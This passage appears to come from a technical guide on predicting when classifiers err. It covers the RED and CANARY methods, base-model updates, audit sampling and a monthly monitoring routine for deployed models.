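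On ordinary errors, RED had a significantly higher AUPR-Error than softmax confidence on 90 of 122 small datasets and was not significantly worse on any. The gains on image data were smaller. With a VGG-16 base model on CIFAR-10, AUPR-Error was 49.8% for RED, 47.0% for softmax confidence, 45.7% for ConfidNet and 42.0% for Introspection-Net. Introspection-Net, a neural network that predicts correctness from the base model's logits, is the closest of these methods to an ordinary risk classifier. It did worse than softmax confidence, but its training labels include those from the base model's own training samples, which have the drawbacks described earlier.

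Qiu and Miikkulainen also added random noise samples to 125 datasets and used the variance to detect them. Measured by AUPR, the variance did better than softmax confidence on 101 datasets and worse on 11. On the more realistic task of separating house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, AUPR was 86.3% for the variance and 83.0% for softmax confidence. They suggest using the corrected confidence and the variance together, so that a system could treat a familiar but difficult input differently from an unfamiliar one. RED needs some errors to learn from, so it cannot help if the base model is right on every available sample.

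### CANARY

Shin and Kim's CANARY, the method whose average results an earlier section gave, needs no error labels for training a second network. It combines softmax confidence with a measure of how unusual an image's internal features are for its predicted class:

1. Take the base model's final features for the training images that it classified correctly, and remove the 512 directions in which they vary most. Softmax confidence already reflects most of the information in those directions.
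2. For a new image, measure the distance between what remains of its features and its 100th nearest neighbour among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert this distance to s_r, the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance. Convert softmax confidence to a similar share, s_m, so that small values of either are suspicious.
4. Compute w ln s_m + (1 − w) ln s_r, choosing the weight w on ordinary validation images. A higher total means a safer answer.

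With w = 0.8, an image with s_m = 0.5 and s_r = 0.01 scores −1.48. An image with s_m = 0.3 and s_r = 0.5 scores −1.10, so it ranks as safer despite its lower softmax confidence.

Shin and Kim tested five ImageNet base models under 77 conditions each. Seventy-five of the conditions came from applying 15 artificial corruptions at five strengths. The other two were ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard for image classifiers, and ImageNet-R, which contains drawings and other renditions of the objects. Across the 385 combinations of model and condition, CANARY matched or beat softmax confidence in 382 on excess AURC and in 379 on AUROC. It never trailed softmax confidence by more than 0.0002 in AUROC.

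The table gives the AUROC gain over softmax confidence in percentage points. ObjectNet is a set of photographs that is not among the 385 conditions.

| Base model | Artificial noise | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Swin-B | 0.68 | 1.13 | 1.91 | 1.46 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.31 | 1.35 | 1.46 | 0.77 |
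| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.45 | 1.56 | 2.80 | 1.74 |

The gains were consistent but small, and were largest on natural shifts. The 385 conditions are also not independent, since most are altered copies of the same validation images. On the hardest problem, ImageNet-A, CANARY's AUROC with a ResNet-50 was 0.556, only slightly above chance.

Its main advantage over other feature-based scores is that it rarely ranks errors worse than softmax confidence does. One of those scores, fDBD, ranked errors better on ImageNet-R for all five base models, but in its worst condition its AUROC was 0.066 below that of softmax confidence. Another score's AUROC fell as much as 0.438 below. Scores that measure only how unusual an input is can even tend to rate correct predictions as riskier than errors. For the vision transformer on ImageNet-R, one such score had an AUROC of 0.353, compared with 0.827 for softmax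 confidence.

CANARY cannot detect a shifted image whose features look typical of a wrong class, because nothing about those features is unusual. Its scores also only rank samples and are not probabilities.

None of the 19 competing methods was a trained risk classifier, so the results do not show that CANARY beats one. CANARY is still a stronger baseline for shifted images than softmax confidence alone. The developer can also add the distance as an input to the logistic regression that combines the risk logit with softmax confidence. Its weight should be fitted on data that includes some realistic shifts, because a signal that adds little on ordinary inputs may help more on unusual ones.

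### When the base model changes

Error labels are specific to one base model. Suppose the model is updated, and the old and new versions each get 700 of the 10,000 held-out inputs wrong, but only 420 of those inputs are the same. Accuracy is unchanged, but 280 of the 700 old error labels (40%) are now false, and 280 inputs that the new model gets wrong are still labeled as correct.

A risk classifier that uses a model's internal features may fail completely after the model is updated, because the same feature can mean something different in the new model. A classifier that uses raw inputs should degrade less. Smaller changes, such as a different image size or a new prompt for a language model, also affect the risk scores.

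New error labels are easy to get if the developer still has labelled inputs that the updated model did not train on. The developer can relabel the updated model's answers as right or wrong and retrain the risk classifier.

### When only flagged inputs get labels

After deployment, a developer often learns the correct answer only for inputs that a person reviews. In the invented example, reviewers find 540 errors among the 2,000 inputs they check but never see the other 160 errors. If the developer retrains the risk classifier on the reviewed inputs alone, its training data includes no inputs scored below the cut-off. A new kind of error that gets a low risk value can then go undetected indefinitely.

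Reviewing a random sample of accepted inputs corrects this. If reviewers check 300 of the 8,000 accepted inputs, each one represents 8,000/300, or 26.7, inputs and should have that weight in the loss. About 6 of the 300 should be errors, which represent 160 errors among all accepted inputs. Adding the 540 errors among the flagged inputs gives the correct total of 700. The estimate of 160 is imprecise, with a standard error of about 65, so the developer should combine several of these audits with older held-out data that is still valid before retraining.

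Robots can sometimes collect labels without people. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) describes robots that check whether their perception is consistent across sensors and over time, and use disagreements to train an error predictor in the place where they work. The check provides labels for accepted inputs too, and the predictor can keep improving after deployment. Some labels may still be wrong, because two sensors that fail together may give the same wrong answer.

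### Monitoring the system

Tests for changed inputs are a poor guide to how much reliability falls. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a method that outputs sets of possible answers. Three standard tests detected a shift in all eight of the paper's main tasks, but their results had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the loss of reliability.

The risk values themselves can serve as a more relevant alarm. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) uses a trained error estimator to detect a rise in a model's errors, and the estimator only has to rank most inputs correctly. In the invented example, the share of inputs above the cut-off doubles from 20% to 40% when known hard inputs become more common. But the share falls to 18% with the new kind of input and stays at 20% with changed labels, so the alarm would miss the two more harmful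 changes. Monitoring therefore also requires some labels.

#### How many accepted inputs to audit

If a random audit of n accepted inputs finds no errors, the 95% upper bound b on their error rate satisfies (1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05, so

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 300 inputs, the bound is 0.99%.

| Errors found among 300 | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
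| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

To pass such an audit, a system needs an error rate well below the limit. A system with a true rate of 0.2% would get through 300 inputs without an error only 55% of the time. To support a limit of 0.1%, an audit would need about 3,000 inputs without an error.

An audit of 300 samples can still reveal large changes. In the invented system, it should find about 6 errors normally, 25 after the change in labels and 32 after the new inputs arrive. An alarm at 12 or more errors would almost certainly catch either change, with about a 2% chance of a false alarm per audit. Monthly audits would produce at least one false alarm in about one year out of five.

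Checking a deployed model more often makes false alarms more likely. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) provides a test that controls the overall rate of false alarms under continuous monitoring. The test works when only some labels are available or when they arrive late.

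#### A monthly routine

1. Record the share of inputs in each risk band and the share with a high score for unfamiliarity.
2. Draw 300 accepted inputs at random and ask reviewers to label them without seeing the base model's answers.
3. Compare the error rate in each band with its risk value, using ordinary reviews for the flagged bands and audits for the accepted ones.
4. Combine several months of audits when a band has few errors. A single audit should find only about two in the safest band.
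5. Look for a common feature among the errors in accepted inputs, such as a new camera or a new product.

The response depends on what the developer finds:

| Finding | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| More flagged inputs, but each band still has the expected error rate | More known hard inputs | Add reviewers or reconsider the cut-off |
| Error rates too high or too low in every band, but in the same order | A general change in the error rate | Refit the calibration |
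| Too many errors among accepted inputs, mostly of one kind | New inputs or changed labels | Send that kind of input to review, collect labels and retrain |
| A new version of the base model | Old error labels no longer apply | Relabel, retrain and recalibrate before release |
| The risk value no longer ranks errors better than softmax confidence | Any of these changes | Use softmax confidence until a new risk classifier passes the test |

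Retraining on a fixed schedule does not remove the need to find out why a risk classifier is failing. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, quarterly retraining raised the share of answer sets containing the right answer by 18.9 percentage points on one task, but this result came from a single run and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On another task, retraining raised the share only from 0% to 2.2%. The developer should therefore test a retrained risk classifier on recent, randomly chosen inputs that were not used to train it, and replace the old classifier only if the new one performs better.
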